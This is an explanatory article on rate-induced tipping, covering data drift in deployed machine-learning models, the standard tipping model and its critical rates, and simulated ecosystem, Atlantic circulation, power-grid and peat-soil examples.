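# Rate-induced tipping and sudden failure of AI systems under slow drift

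## Drift after deployment and what it means for a system to be stable

Rate-induced tipping is a kind of failure that mathematicians study in systems exposed to changing conditions, such as climates, ecosystems and power grids. The system would be stable if conditions stopped changing at any moment, and it fails only because they change faster than it can follow. Machine-learning systems also face changing conditions, since engineers train a model on data from one period and use it in another. Their operators therefore have reason to ask whether a system can pass every stability check while conditions change slowly and still fail suddenly. Mathematicians have proved that this can happen in some mathematical models. The evidence for deployed AI systems is thinner, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of system.

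### What changes after deployment

Distribution shift is a change, after training, in the data a model receives or in the correct answers for that data. For example, developers train a spam filter for text messages on messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate. The filter then sorts new messages for years while senders change their wording and tricks.

*SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) reports a test of how drift affects spam filters. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on a widely used older collection of text messages. It classified 99.73% of held-out messages from that collection correctly, but only 53.45% of a newer set containing spam that people reported between 2020 and 2023. On the newer set, it still passed 99.7% of legitimate messages but caught only 7.2% of the spam, down from about 98%. A filter built on Mixtral, a large language model, and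 trained on the same older collection was 90.4% accurate on the newer set, and about 96% accurate when given five recent spam messages as examples. The test compares only two periods, so it cannot show whether accuracy fell suddenly or steadily, and some of the gap may come from differences between the two collections other than age.

If X is a message and Y is its correct label, then P(X) is how often each sort of message turns up, and P(Y|X) is how likely a given message is to be spam. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses the field's usual names: covariate shift when P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, concept drift when P(Y|X) changes, and label shift when P(Y), here the overall share of spam, changes. In practice these shifts tend to occur together.

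Email offers a well-measured case of changed inputs. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimated that language models wrote at least about 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025, against practically none before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. The wording changed, but the correct label for an unwanted advertisement stayed the same. With changed answers, the correct label for the same kind of message changes. For example, a text asking the reader to follow a link and rearrange a delivery might be genuine in most cases one year and fraudulent in most cases the next, with almost the same wording. An operator can see changed inputs in the messages themselves, but detecting changed answers typically requires fresh labels, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out,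 and labels often come late.

Drift also has a shape in time. In abrupt drift, one distribution replaces another at a single moment. In gradual drift the old and the new coexist for a while, and the new one takes a growing share. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) writes this as

P_t = (1 − s(t)) P_A + s(t) P_B,

where P_A is the old distribution, P_B the new one, and s(t) a share that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The email figures fit that pattern, with s at roughly a half after two and a half years. Incremental drift has no such mixing: a single distribution slides continuously, as when prices in advertisements creep up. Some drift also recurs, for instance with the seasons, as *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) notes. Abrupt drift gives a monitor a sharp signal. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*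 (2026), the gradual and incremental kinds may stay below a monitor's alarm limits for long periods.

Holzinger and Colletti trained many kinds of network on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts up to successive dates, then tested them on later data. Performance generally declined gradually as the gap in time widened, and the models that were most accurate within their own period declined fastest. None of this explains why a system would fail suddenly under slow drift. That requires an additional mechanism, and dynamical systems theory describes one.

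### A ball in a well

The theory describes a system by its state and its inputs. The state is the set of numbers one would need to know now in order to work out what the system does next. The inputs are the outside conditions that act on it. For a spam filter that retrains every week, the state could be its current weights and the input the current mix of messages. (A fixed model, whose weights and memory never change with use, carries no such state from week to week; an adapting system does.)

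Feudel (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in ecosystems and climate*, explains stability with a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball's position is the state, and the input sets the shape and position of the hills. The ball has no momentum, so it rolls downhill at a speed that depends on the slope and stops at the bottom of a valley, which is a stable equilibrium. The equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of positions from which the ball would roll to that bottom. The hilltop at the edge of the basin is the tipping threshold, and a ball pushed over it rolls away instead of returning.

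The picture is exact for systems with one state variable and for a special class of larger ones. Most systems with many variables have no true landscape, though mathematicians can often construct a substitute. Their threshold is a surface instead of a single hilltop, and it can be hard to locate. The picture still helps separate two properties that the word "stable" often conflates. One is how steeply the ground rises near the bottom of the valley, which governs how fast the ball returns, and the other is how far away the hilltop is. The hilltop can be close even when the valley is steep at the bottom.

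### The linear stability check

The standard test of stability measures only the steepness near the bottom. Let x be the state and λ the input, and suppose the state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, λ).

An equilibrium is a value x* at which f is zero, so the state stays constant. If λ is held fixed, a small displacement δ from x* approximately obeys dδ/dt = aδ, where a is the slope of f at x*, called the eigenvalue. The solution is δ(t) = δ(0)e^(at). The equilibrium is stable if a is negative, because the displacement then shrinks toward zero, whereas a positive a makes it grow.

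The eigenvalue also gives the recovery time, 1/|a|. About 63% of a small disturbance has gone after one recovery time and about 95% after three. With an eigenvalue of −0.1 per day, the recovery time is ten days. A system with many state variables has a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, instead of a single slope, and this matrix has several eigenvalues. All of them must have negative real parts for the system to be stable, and the one whose real part is closest to zero sets the slowest recovery.

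Very simple learners also have a recovery time. One example is a running average that multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor α at each step. After an abrupt drift, the average covers half the distance to its new value in ln 2 / ln(1/α) observations, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. For α = 0.99, that is about 69 observations.

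### What the check leaves out

The linear check holds the input constant, but the input changes after deployment. A system is autonomous if its rules stay the same over time and non-autonomous if they change, as they do when a changing input Λ(t) replaces the constant λ. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, relate the two through the frozen system, which is the system as it would behave if its input stayed at its present value. Each input value has its own frozen system with its own equilibrium, so a changing input produces a moving equilibrium.

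When its input keeps changing, a system generally trails behind its moving equilibrium, and the distance between the two is called the lag. An eigenvalue computed with the input fixed at its present value shows how a small disturbance would fade if the drift stopped today. It does not measure the lag or show whether the lag has brought the system close to its threshold.

The gap between frozen and actual behaviour can be as wide as one likes. *A Treatise on Stability of Autonomous and Non-autonomous Systems* (2013) works through a system with two state variables:

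dx₁/dt = −x₁ + e^(2t) x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

At every instant both eigenvalues are −1, so a stability check at any moment passes. But x₂ shrinks only like e^(−t), while the factor that feeds it into x₁ grows like e^(2t). Their product grows like e^t, so x₁ grows without limit unless x₂ starts at exactly zero. This shows that a system can be stable when frozen at any moment and still be unstable as it changes over time. The example is extreme, because the coupling between the variables grows without limit, and it is not a case of rate-induced tipping, because the equilibrium stays at zero throughout.

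Frozen checks are still worth running. Mazenc and Malisoff, in *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems*, describe a popular method in control engineering that uses the stability of the frozen system to prove that the slowly changing system is stable too. Wieczorek and colleagues prove a related result for moving equilibria. If the equilibrium stays stable along the whole path of the input, the system will follow it as closely as one likes, provided the input changes slowly enough. The eigenvalue check tests the stability condition but not whether the input changes slowly enough, which needs a separate check.

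### Three kinds of tipping

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) sorts sudden failures under changing inputs into three kinds, and this classification is now standard.

Bifurcation-induced tipping happens when the input reaches a value at which the stable state disappears or becomes unstable. In the landscape, the valley flattens until it no longer holds the ball. If the input goes past that value and stays past it, changing the input more slowly only postpones the failure.

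Noise-induced tipping happens when random disturbances push a system out of a stable state. A chance run of small disturbances can do this even when the underlying conditions stay the same. Feudel classifies tipping caused by a single large disturbance separately, as shock-induced tipping.

Rate-induced tipping happens when the input changes too fast for the system to follow, even though the system is stable at every fixed value of the input. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) describes the system as a ball in a well that keeps its shape while sliding sideways. The faster the well slides, the further up its side the ball ends up, and above a critical rate the ball goes over the edge. This can happen without the input ever reaching a value at which the well disappears. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues,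 2023) emphasizes this point for readers used to thinking of tipping points as critical levels.

Ashwin and colleagues produced each of the three kinds of tipping by itself in one simple model of the Earth's energy balance, which is good evidence that they are separate mechanisms. Real failures can mix them. For example, a system that already lags far behind its equilibrium needs a smaller random kick to tip. Only bifurcation-induced tipping requires a loss of stability at some value of the input, so a system could pass the linear stability check at every input value the drift passes through and still tip.

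### What counts as slow

"Slow" here means slow relative to the system's recovery time. Suppose the conditions around a system drift steadily for three months and then stop, moving the equilibrium by some distance D. In a simple linear model, a system with a recovery time of one week lags the equilibrium by about 8% of D when the drift ends. If the recovery time is one year, the lag is about 88% of D, and the system has barely begun to respond. The drift is equally gradual in both cases, but it affects the system with the one-year recovery time almost as a sudden jump would.

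Whether a lag of that size does harm depends on where the threshold is. Let R be the distance from the equilibrium to the threshold and v the speed at which the equilibrium moves. Ashwin and colleagues use R/v, the time the equilibrium takes to move that distance, as the timescale of the drift and compare it with the slowest recovery time of the frozen system. The system stays close to the moving equilibrium when R/v is much longer than the recovery time, and rate-induced tipping becomes possible when the two are similar. This rule of thumb comes from a linear model, and the exact critical rate also depends on the shape and size of the change.

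The speed in that comparison is the equilibrium's, which may be very different from the input's. If a small change in the input moves the equilibrium a long way, the equilibrium can move fast even when the input changes slowly. Wieczorek and colleagues point out that tipping can then occur at input rates well below the system's own rate of recovery, and they describe such change as happening "slowly but too fast". If each unit of input shifts the equilibrium by ten units instead of one, an input changing a tenth as fast puts the system at the same risk.

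## How a moving input carries a stable system past its threshold

One short equation is enough to show rate-induced tipping from start to finish. Ashwin and colleagues introduced it as an example, and later papers on the subject treat it as the standard model:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

As before, x is the state and λ the input. The system is stable by the same margin at every fixed λ, but it still fails if λ rises far enough and fast enough. We can calculate how fast λ must rise using ordinary algebra.

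### A system with no unsafe input value

When λ is fixed, the right-hand side is zero at x = −λ − 1 and x = −λ + 1. Between these values, (x + λ)² is less than 1, so x falls toward the lower one. Below the lower value, x rises toward it, so x = −λ − 1 is the stable state. Above the upper value, x keeps rising, so x = −λ + 1 is the tipping threshold.

The slope of the right-hand side is 2(x + λ). At the stable state this slope is the eigenvalue, −2, so the recovery time is half a time unit. If a real system recovered in a week, one time unit of the model would stand for two weeks. At the threshold the slope is +2, so small displacements grow there as fast as they shrink near the stable state.

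Raising the input λ shifts the stable state and the threshold to the left by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 2. The eigenvalue doesn't change either. With λ = 0 the stable state is at −1 and the threshold at +1, and with λ = 10 they are at −11 and −9. Because the stable state exists for every λ, bifurcation-induced tipping is impossible, and because the equation contains no noise, noise-induced tipping is too. Any tipping must therefore come from the movement of the input.

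Beyond the threshold, x reaches infinity in a finite time. With λ held at 0, it takes about 1.5 time units starting from x = 1.1. The equation describes the system only near one stable state and its threshold, so "infinity" stands for wherever a real system goes after it leaves that region.

### Steady drift

Now let the input grow at a constant rate r, so that λ = rt. The stable state slides to the left at speed r and the threshold follows behind it at the same speed. It helps to measure the state from a point that slides along with them, which means using y = x + λ instead of x. In this moving coordinate the moving equilibrium always sits at y = −1 and the frozen system's threshold at y = +1. Since dy/dt is dx/dt plus dλ/dt,

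dy/dt = y² − 1 + r

Time and the input have both dropped out, and only the rate remains. The steady states satisfy y² = 1 − r, so for r below 1 there are two of them, −√(1 − r) and +√(1 − r). The lower one is stable. A system that settles there slides along with the well at a constant lag:

lag = 1 − √(1 − r)

At r = 0.75, √(1 − r) is 0.5 and the lag is also 0.5. The upper steady state, +√(1 − r), separates states that keep following from states that escape while the drift lasts. It lies at +0.5, closer to the system than the frozen threshold at +1. The drift therefore pushes the state up the side of the well and moves the boundary closer to it.

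| Drift rate r | Lag | Linear estimate of the lag, r/2 | Distance left to the boundary | Recovery time during the drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

At r = 1 the two steady states meet at y = 0, and above it there are none, so the critical rate for steady drift is 1. The original equation gives the same rate without a change of coordinate. Since (x + λ)² is never negative, dx/dt is never less than −1, so the state cannot move left faster than speed 1. A well that keeps sliding left faster than that will leave the state behind.

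The linear estimate of the lag in the table is the drift rate divided by 2, the size of the eigenvalue. It is accurate for slow drift but poor near the critical rate. If the linear model held all the way to the threshold, the lag would reach 2 only at r = 4, which is four times the true critical rate. Ashwin and colleagues explain that the pull toward the stable state weakens as the system moves away from it. They correct the linear model with an "effective" distance to the threshold, which here is 0.5 instead of 2. Calculating that distance requires knowing the true critical rate, so the correction can only describe the error after the fact. The rule of thumb that compares the drift's timescale with the recovery time is also unreliable near the critical rate. At that rate, the well takes two time units, or four recovery times, to slide across the gap, which many people would consider a comfortable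 margin.

A different well can have the same eigenvalue and a quite different critical rate. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, study a system with two stable states and a threshold between them,

dx/dt = −(x − λ)(x − λ − 1)(x − λ + 1)

Both stable states have eigenvalue −2, as in the standard model, but the threshold is only 1 away from each. When λ rises steadily, the stable states and the threshold move upward together, and the system can no longer follow the upper stable state if the rate exceeds 2/(3√3), or about 0.38. The critical rate in the standard model is 1, so systems with the same eigenvalue can have different critical rates. After tipping, this system falls toward the lower stable state and follows it upward from then on.

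The critical rate of 1 also depends on where the system starts. A state that begins above +√(1 − r) is already past the boundary when the drift starts. Ashwin and colleagues calculate that for a start at y₀ between 0 and 1, the critical rate falls to 1 − y₀². Systems that an earlier disturbance has pushed to y = 0.5 or y = 0.8 would both recover if the input stayed fixed, but the first tips at any drift rate above 0.75 and the second at any rate above 0.36.

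### Slightly too fast

At r = 1.1 the equation becomes dy/dt = y² + 0.1, which is positive everywhere, so the system has no equilibrium and the state keeps falling behind. The exact solution is a tangent curve, and a system that starts at the bottom of the well, y = −1, escapes to infinity after about 9 time units, or 18 recovery times.

The lag grows very unevenly over those 9 units. At the start it grows at speed 1.1, because the well is moving away and the pull toward it has not yet built up. Near y = 0 it grows at only 0.1, because the state is moving at speed 1, almost as fast as the well. The lag stays between 0.5 and 1.5 for about 6.4 of the 9 units. The state reaches the frozen threshold at y = +1 after 8 units and covers everything beyond it in the last one. For most of this time the system looks like one that trails its equilibrium at a large and nearly constant distance.

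The escape takes longer the closer the drift is to the critical rate. It takes about 30 time units at r = 1.01 and about 98 at r = 1.001. Cutting the excess speed to a hundredth makes the escape take roughly ten times longer. So a drift can exceed the critical rate for a long time before the system escapes, and the system won't escape if the drift slows down early enough.

A system can fall further and further behind its equilibrium without tipping. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau give the example dx/dt = −(x − e^(rt)), whose equilibrium grows exponentially. The lag grows without limit at every positive r, but the system has no threshold, and all solutions converge to a single path whatever the rate. Many mathematicians define rate-induced tipping as a failure to end up at the moving equilibrium. Under that definition, this harmless system would have tipped at every positive r, and so would the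 standard model under a slow steady drift, because its lag never shrinks to zero. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau therefore propose that tipping happens when the path that attracts nearby states stops attracting them. The two definitions agree, under standard assumptions, for systems with one state variable and an input that eventually comes to rest.

### A ramp that stops

Most drifts end. Ritchie and Sieber let the input rise from 0 to a final value λmax according to

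dλ/dt = ελ(λmax − λ)

The input rises slowly from 0, moves fastest halfway up, and slows again as it approaches λmax. Its peak rate is ελmax²/4. Doubling ε halves the time the rise takes. Ritchie and colleagues recommend defining critical rates in this way, holding the shape and size of the change fixed and varying only its speed with a single parameter. For comparing ramps of different sizes, the peak rate is a better measure than ε, because the same ε gives a larger ramp a higher peak rate. With ε at 0.5, a rise of 3 has a peak rate of 1.125 and a rise of 4 has a peak rate of 2.

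Some changes in the input are too small to tip the system at any speed. The system starts at x = −1. As the input rises, the stable state moves left and the system follows it, so x can only fall. The threshold also moves left, from +1 to −λmax + 1. If λmax is 2 or less, the threshold stops at −1 or to the right of it, so it never reaches the system's position, and the system recovers however steep the ramp is.

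For larger changes the critical case has a simple form. Suppose the state begins at the old stable state and ends exactly on the new threshold. In the moving coordinate it must go from y = −1 to y = +1 while λ goes from 0 to λmax. Try a straight line:

y = −1 + 2λ/λmax

Along this line dy/dt is 2/λmax times dλ/dt, or (2ε/λmax) λ(λmax − λ). The model requires dy/dt to equal y² − 1 + dλ/dt, and on the line y² − 1 works out at −(4/λmax²) λ(λmax − λ). Every term contains the factor λ(λmax − λ), which cancels and leaves

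2ε/λmax = ε − 4/λmax²

Solving for ε gives the critical value:

ε = 4/[λmax(λmax − 2)]

For λmax = 3 this is 4/3. Ritchie and Sieber credit that value to Perryman and Wieczorek, whose *Adapting to a Changing Environment* (2014) treats thresholds in systems with several timescales. The general formula comes from Perryman's doctoral thesis of 2015, according to Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping*. Multiplying by λmax²/4 turns it into a critical peak rate:

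peak rate = λmax/(λmax − 2)

Each size of ramp has only one critical value of ε. A larger ε gives the state less time to respond at each stage of the rise, so the state lags further behind at any given λ. If ε is below the critical value, the state therefore stays under the critical line and recovers, while any larger ε tips the system.

| Total rise λmax | Critical ε | Critical peak rate | Time for the middle 80% of the rise, at the critical rate |
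|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | none | none | – |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 22 | 0.009 | 1.1 | 22 |

A long ramp tips the system at a peak rate just above 1, the critical rate for steady drift, because the input stays near its peak rate long enough for the state to fall all the way behind. A short ramp ends sooner, so the system tolerates a higher peak. In the last row, the total rise is 22, and the system tips if the input covers the middle 80% of that rise in less than 22 time units. That is 44 recovery times, which is slow by most standards.

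Ritchie and Sieber show that this pattern does not depend on the exact equation. They find that, for a broad class of systems in which the input shifts the landscape, the critical peak rate of a long, gentle ramp equals the steady-drift value plus a correction. The correction is proportional to the peak rate divided by the size of the rise, and it vanishes as the ramp gets longer. Their estimate uses only the system's behaviour near the point where the two steady states meet.

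Judging whether a change will tip the system requires knowing both its size and its speed. At a peak rate of 1.5, the system withstands a rise of 5 but tips with a rise of 7. For a rise of 3, it withstands a peak rate of 2 but tips at 4. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) therefore plots tipping against both the magnitude and the rate of the change. The border between changes that cause tipping and those that don't is a smooth curve in the standard model, but it has tongues and wiggles in the paper's ecosystem model.

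The shape of the ramp also matters. Suppose the input covers the same distance of 3 at a constant speed, starting and stopping abruptly. Solving the steady-drift equation for the time it takes to go from y = −1 to y = +1 gives a critical speed of about 2.16, compared with a peak rate of 3 for the smooth ramp. The critical speed is lower because the abrupt ramp moves at full speed throughout, while the smooth ramp reaches its peak rate only for a moment. A limit on the rate of change alone would be too strict for some ramps or too lax for others, because the outcome also depends on how long the change lasts and how its speed varies.

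### Exceeding the steady-drift limit and recovering

A ramp in *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) shows how speed and duration together determine whether a system tips. The ramp has λmax = 3 and ε = 1. Its rate peaks at 2.25, more than twice the critical rate of 1 for steady drift, and stays above 1 for about 1.3 time units. During that interval the system has no steady state in the moving coordinate, but it still recovers because ε is below 4/3.

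The lag in this example climbs to about 1.4. The system could not sustain a lag above 1 under steady drift, but here the drift is already slowing. When the rate falls back through 1, the pair of steady states reappears at y = 0 and moves apart, with the state now above the upper one. That upper steady state is the boundary for the current drift rate, so the system is on the unsafe side and still moving up. The boundary moves up faster, overtakes the state, and leaves it on the safe side. Ritchie and Sieber describe this sequence for all ramps whose peak lies between the steady-drift value and the critical value.

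### The path at exactly the critical rate

When ε is exactly critical, the system follows the straight line from the old stable state to the new threshold. For λmax = 3, it moves from x = −1 to x = −2, while the stable state moves from −1 to −4 and the threshold from +1 to −2. Mathematicians call a path that joins two equilibria a connecting orbit, or heteroclinic connection. *Rate and Noise-Induced Tipping Working in Concert* (2022) finds the same connection in this model, with the system tracking the stable state below ε = 4/3 and escaping above it.

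The same idea applies to more complicated systems in which no straight line solves the equation. Wieczorek and colleagues treat the input as an extra state variable and include the values it approaches in the distant past and future. Finding the critical rate then means finding a connecting orbit, which standard software can do numerically. *Rate-Induced Tipping in a Non-Uniformly Moving Habitat* (2026) applies this method to a population whose habitat shifts and finds a critical rate of about 0.967 in one case. The connecting orbit exists only at that rate, and it separates survival from extinction.

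A system does not always have a single critical rate. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) limits that claim to systems that go from one steady state to another, and describes chaotic systems by a range of tipping probabilities. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) proves that if the edge of the final basin of attraction is a fractal, there are infinitely many critical rates, and a system that tips at one rate of change can avoid tipping at a slightly faster one. This complication does not arise in the standard model, because its threshold is a single point.

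The critical path also explains why the escape happens late. On this path the lag equals 2λ/λmax, so it grows in proportion to the distance the input has covered and reaches the full gap of 2 only as the input stops. Systems driven slightly below and slightly above the critical rate both stay close to this path for nearly the whole ramp. They separate near the new threshold, where the slower-driven system returns to the stable state and the faster-driven one escapes.

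Even there, the state moves away from the threshold slowly at first, because the threshold is an unstable equilibrium. Small distances from it double every 0.35 time units, so a state that arrives 0.001 beyond it takes around 3.5 time units to move about 1 away. For λmax = 3, that is three times as long as the middle 80% of the ramp. Ritchie and Sieber accordingly note that just above the critical rate, the escape becomes visible only when the input is nearly at rest. Someone watching the input and the state could easily conclude that the system had survived the change, then see it fail under calm conditions. The delay also gives an operator some time to intervene. At rates far above the critical one, the delay largely disappears because the threshold overtakes the state during the ramp.

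### A bifurcation in the rate, though not in the input

Rate-induced tipping happens without a bifurcation in the input λ, but under steady drift there is a bifurcation in the rate r. In the original coordinate, λ is the parameter, and the stable state exists at every fixed value of λ. In the moving coordinate, λ disappears and r is an ordinary fixed parameter. As r increases, the two steady states in this coordinate approach each other, then merge at r = 1 and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation.

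Ashwin and colleagues warn against confusing this with bifurcation-induced tipping, since r stays constant during any one run. At r = 1 the system can no longer follow the equilibrium, though the equilibrium itself remains intact. The move to a sliding coordinate works only because the input shifts the landscape without deforming it. If the well also changed shape, λ would remain in the equation and steady drift would no longer reduce to a fixed parameter.

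With a ramp that stops, the argument changes again, because the rate is no longer constant. Ritchie and Sieber write the model in the moving coordinate as

dy/dt = y² − p(t), with p(t) = 1 − ελ(λmax − λ)

The steady states exist while p is positive. During the ramp p falls from 1, may go below zero, and then returns to 1. Crossing zero is necessary for tipping but not sufficient, as the ramp with ε = 1 showed. Whether the system tips depends on whether the state moves far enough before p recovers, and that depends on the entire course of the ramp.

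Mathematicians can still call rate-induced tipping a bifurcation if they apply the term to whole paths instead of steady states. At the critical rate, the path that attracts its neighbours collides with the path that repels them. *Critical transitions for scalar nonautonomous systems with concave nonlinearities* (2023) proves that, for a class of one-variable equations, every tipping point is a collision of this kind, whether the speed or the size of the change causes it. The standard model belongs to that class once the sign of x is reversed.

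The result of a stability check depends on the choice of coordinate. With the input frozen, the eigenvalue is −2 at every λ. If the input instead drifts at a constant rate r, the eigenvalue is −2√(1 − r), which rises to −1 at r = 0.75 and to zero at r = 1. The second check detects the danger, but the operator must know how fast the equilibrium is moving and test the system while it moves.

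## When speed of change matters: general conditions and simulated examples

The standard model is unusual because a short formula gives its critical rate. For most systems, researchers have to search for critical rates by simulation. They can first use a simpler test, which needs only the frozen system, to check whether a given change in the input could tip the system at some speed.

### Comparing earlier stable states with later thresholds

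If the input jumps instantly from one value to another, the system has no time to respond and is still at its old stable state. If the threshold has moved past that state, the system tips. If the input makes the same change slowly enough, the system follows its moving equilibrium and does not tip. Ritchie and colleagues point out that at least one critical rate must therefore lie between these two extremes.

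This condition is called threshold instability. Wieczorek and colleagues define a stable state as threshold unstable over a range of inputs if its position at one input value lies on the threshold for another value, and small changes in the two values move it from one side of the threshold to the other. If the threshold also separates the basins of two or more stable states, the condition is called basin instability.

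The standard model is threshold unstable when λ rises by more than 2, which matches the limit worked out earlier. Wieczorek and colleagues use the term forward threshold instability when the threshold passes a position that the stable state previously held. This cannot happen when λ falls, because the stable state and the threshold both move right with the threshold in front. The system therefore survives a fall of any size and speed.

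They prove that threshold instability is sufficient for rate-induced tipping in systems with any number of state variables. The proof assumes that the input settles quickly to a constant at both ends and that the threshold belongs to an unstable equilibrium with a single direction of escape. Under these assumptions, some input running through the same values will tip the system. If a particular input has forward threshold instability, some version of it that takes the same values in the same order, but with different timing, will cause tipping. Speeding up the whole change by a constant factor is enough in the simplest cases, but the theorem does not guarantee that it always is.

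The condition is necessary only in systems with one state variable. In those systems the state always moves directly toward the equilibrium, so it cannot tip if every earlier stable state lies inside all the later basins. With two or more variables, the state can swing away before it returns, and the boundary can overtake it during the swing. Wieczorek and colleagues cite two-variable examples that tip in this way. A positive result therefore shows that a system can tip, but a negative result rules out tipping only in the one-variable case. The test also doesn't give the critical rate, and it requires locating the threshold, which is usually much harder than finding an eigenvalue.

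### Three simulated systems

Ritchie and colleagues found basin instability in models of an ecosystem, an ocean current and a power grid, and then simulated each under faster and slower changes. The ramp has the same shape in all three models, and a rate parameter r sets its speed. The middle 80% of the ramp takes about 2.5/r.

| | Plants and herbivores | Atlantic circulation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
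| Input | Plant growth rate, from 0.5 to 0.6 per day, and herbivore death rate, from 0.125 to 0.128 per day | Added fresh water, from 0 to 0.365 million cubic metres per second | Reactive power demand, from 5 to 10 model units |
| State | Biomass of plants and of herbivores | Salinity of the North and the tropical Atlantic | Two phase angles, one angular velocity and the voltage |
| Threshold | Basin boundary containing an unstable equilibrium | Repelling closed orbit around the stable state | Boundary of the basin of normal voltage |
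| Critical r for a ramp | About 0.0453 per day | About 0.01645 | No single figure; r = 50, 130 and 400 all cause a blackout, and slow enough ramps do not |

In the ecosystem, the herbivores feed less well when the plants become very dense. If conditions change too quickly, the herbivores die out and the system settles into a second stable state with only plants. At the critical rate, the middle 80% of the change takes about 56 days. When it takes 84 days, the herbivores survive and increase slightly. The change stops about halfway to the level at which coexistence would disappear, so the extinction is not bifurcation-induced tipping.

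The ocean model describes the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a current system that carries warm, salty water north, where it cools and sinks. Fresh water hinders the sinking by making the northern water less dense. In the simulations, the circulation collapses at r = 0.017, about 3% above the critical rate. At exactly the critical rate, the state ends up on the repelling orbit, just as the standard model ends up on its threshold.

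Ritchie and colleagues use these small models with idealised inputs to study kinds of behaviour, not to make forecasts. Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip* (2026), find that speed also matters for the Atlantic in a climate model with around ten million variables. The circulation collapsed when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, but not when it rose by 0.5.

Ritchie and colleagues also give a real example for the power grid, England's near-blackout after the 1990 World Cup semi-final, which they mistakenly call "Euro 1990". The grid's controllers had prepared for high demand when the match ended, but not for extra time and penalties, and demand then rose faster than the controllers could respond. Ritchie and colleagues describe this as arguably rate-induced tipping, but they did not fit their model to it.

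### Changes that reverse

Ritchie and colleagues use a simpler model to explain what happens when the input rises and then returns:

dx/dt = −x[(x − A − sλ)² + λ]

For negative λ this has a stable state at A + sλ + √(−λ), a threshold at A + sλ − √(−λ), and a second stable state at 0. The first stable state and the threshold merge and disappear at λ = 0. The term sλ shifts both of them as λ changes. With A = 3.2 and s = 4, the first stable state is at 1.91 when λ = −0.5. The threshold reaches that position once λ has risen by about 0.29, while the stable state disappears only after a rise of 0.5. Rises between those two sizes tip the system only if they are fast enough. For a rise of 0.4, the system follows the moving stable state at r = 1 and tips at r = 3.

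A ramp that stays up has one critical rate in this range, but a pulse that rises and returns at the same speed can have two. The system follows a slow pulse both ways. A faster pulse tips the system because the return comes too late to bring it back. An even faster pulse ends before the state has moved far, so the system is safe again.

Pulses that go slightly past λ = 0 can have three critical rates:

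- Very slow pulses spend so long beyond λ = 0 that the system tips by bifurcation.
- Somewhat faster ones return in time, and the system survives.
- At higher speeds the system tips because of the rate.
- The fastest pulses are over before the system can react.

The plant–herbivore model has up to two critical rates for pulses of a given size, and the Atlantic model has up to three. In the power grid model, a demand pulse with r = 50 causes a permanent blackout, one with r = 130 causes a temporary voltage drop, and one with r = 400 causes no noticeable disruption. Slowing the fastest pulse to either of the other rates would make the disruption worse. This is why Ritchie and colleagues say that tipping sometimes happens because conditions change more slowly than a critical rate.

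Reversing a dangerous change can itself cause tipping, which is called return tipping. In the same model with the tilt reversed (s = −4) and A = 1.5, the stable state stays above every later threshold as λ rises from −0.5 to −0.1, so the approach to the critical level is safe at any speed. At λ = −0.1 the stable state is at 2.22. If an operator then brings λ back to −0.5, the threshold rises to 2.79, above the system's position at the start of the return. The system does not tip during the return at r = 1 but does at r = 3, even though the input moves away from the critical level throughout.

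### Tipping with only one stable state

In most of these examples the system ends up in a second stable state, but, as Feudel stresses, rate-induced tipping does not require one. An excitable system has a single stable state, but a large enough disturbance sends it on a long excursion before it returns. Some nerve cells behave like this: they adjust if the voltage rises slowly, even to a very high level, but fire if it rises quickly.

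The best-studied example is peat. Microbes decompose peat and release heat, and the warmth speeds up decomposition. Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues (2010), in *Excitability in ramped systems*, analyse a model of this feedback with two state variables, the soil's carbon content C and its temperature T:

dC/dt = P − C k(T)

0.064 dT/dt = C k(T) − 0.129 (T − Tair)

Here P is the carbon that dead plants add each year, Tair is the air temperature, and k(T) is the rate of decomposition, which increases by a factor of 2.5 for every 10 °C of warming. The second equation balances the heat from decomposition against the heat lost to the air. For every fixed air temperature, the system has exactly one equilibrium, and it is stable. At this equilibrium, the soil is about 8.1 °C warmer than the air.

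The danger comes from carbon that has not yet decomposed. The equilibrium carbon stock is 50 kg per square metre when the air is at 0 °C, but only 20 kg at 10 °C. Under slow warming, the surplus decomposes gradually. Under fast warming, the soil heats up while it still holds much of its old stock, so it produces more heat than it would at equilibrium. Once the soil is about 10.9 °C warmer than the air, further soil warming adds heat faster than the air can remove it, and its temperature rises rapidly. Luke and Cox, who first found this behaviour in simulations, named it the compost-bomb instability.

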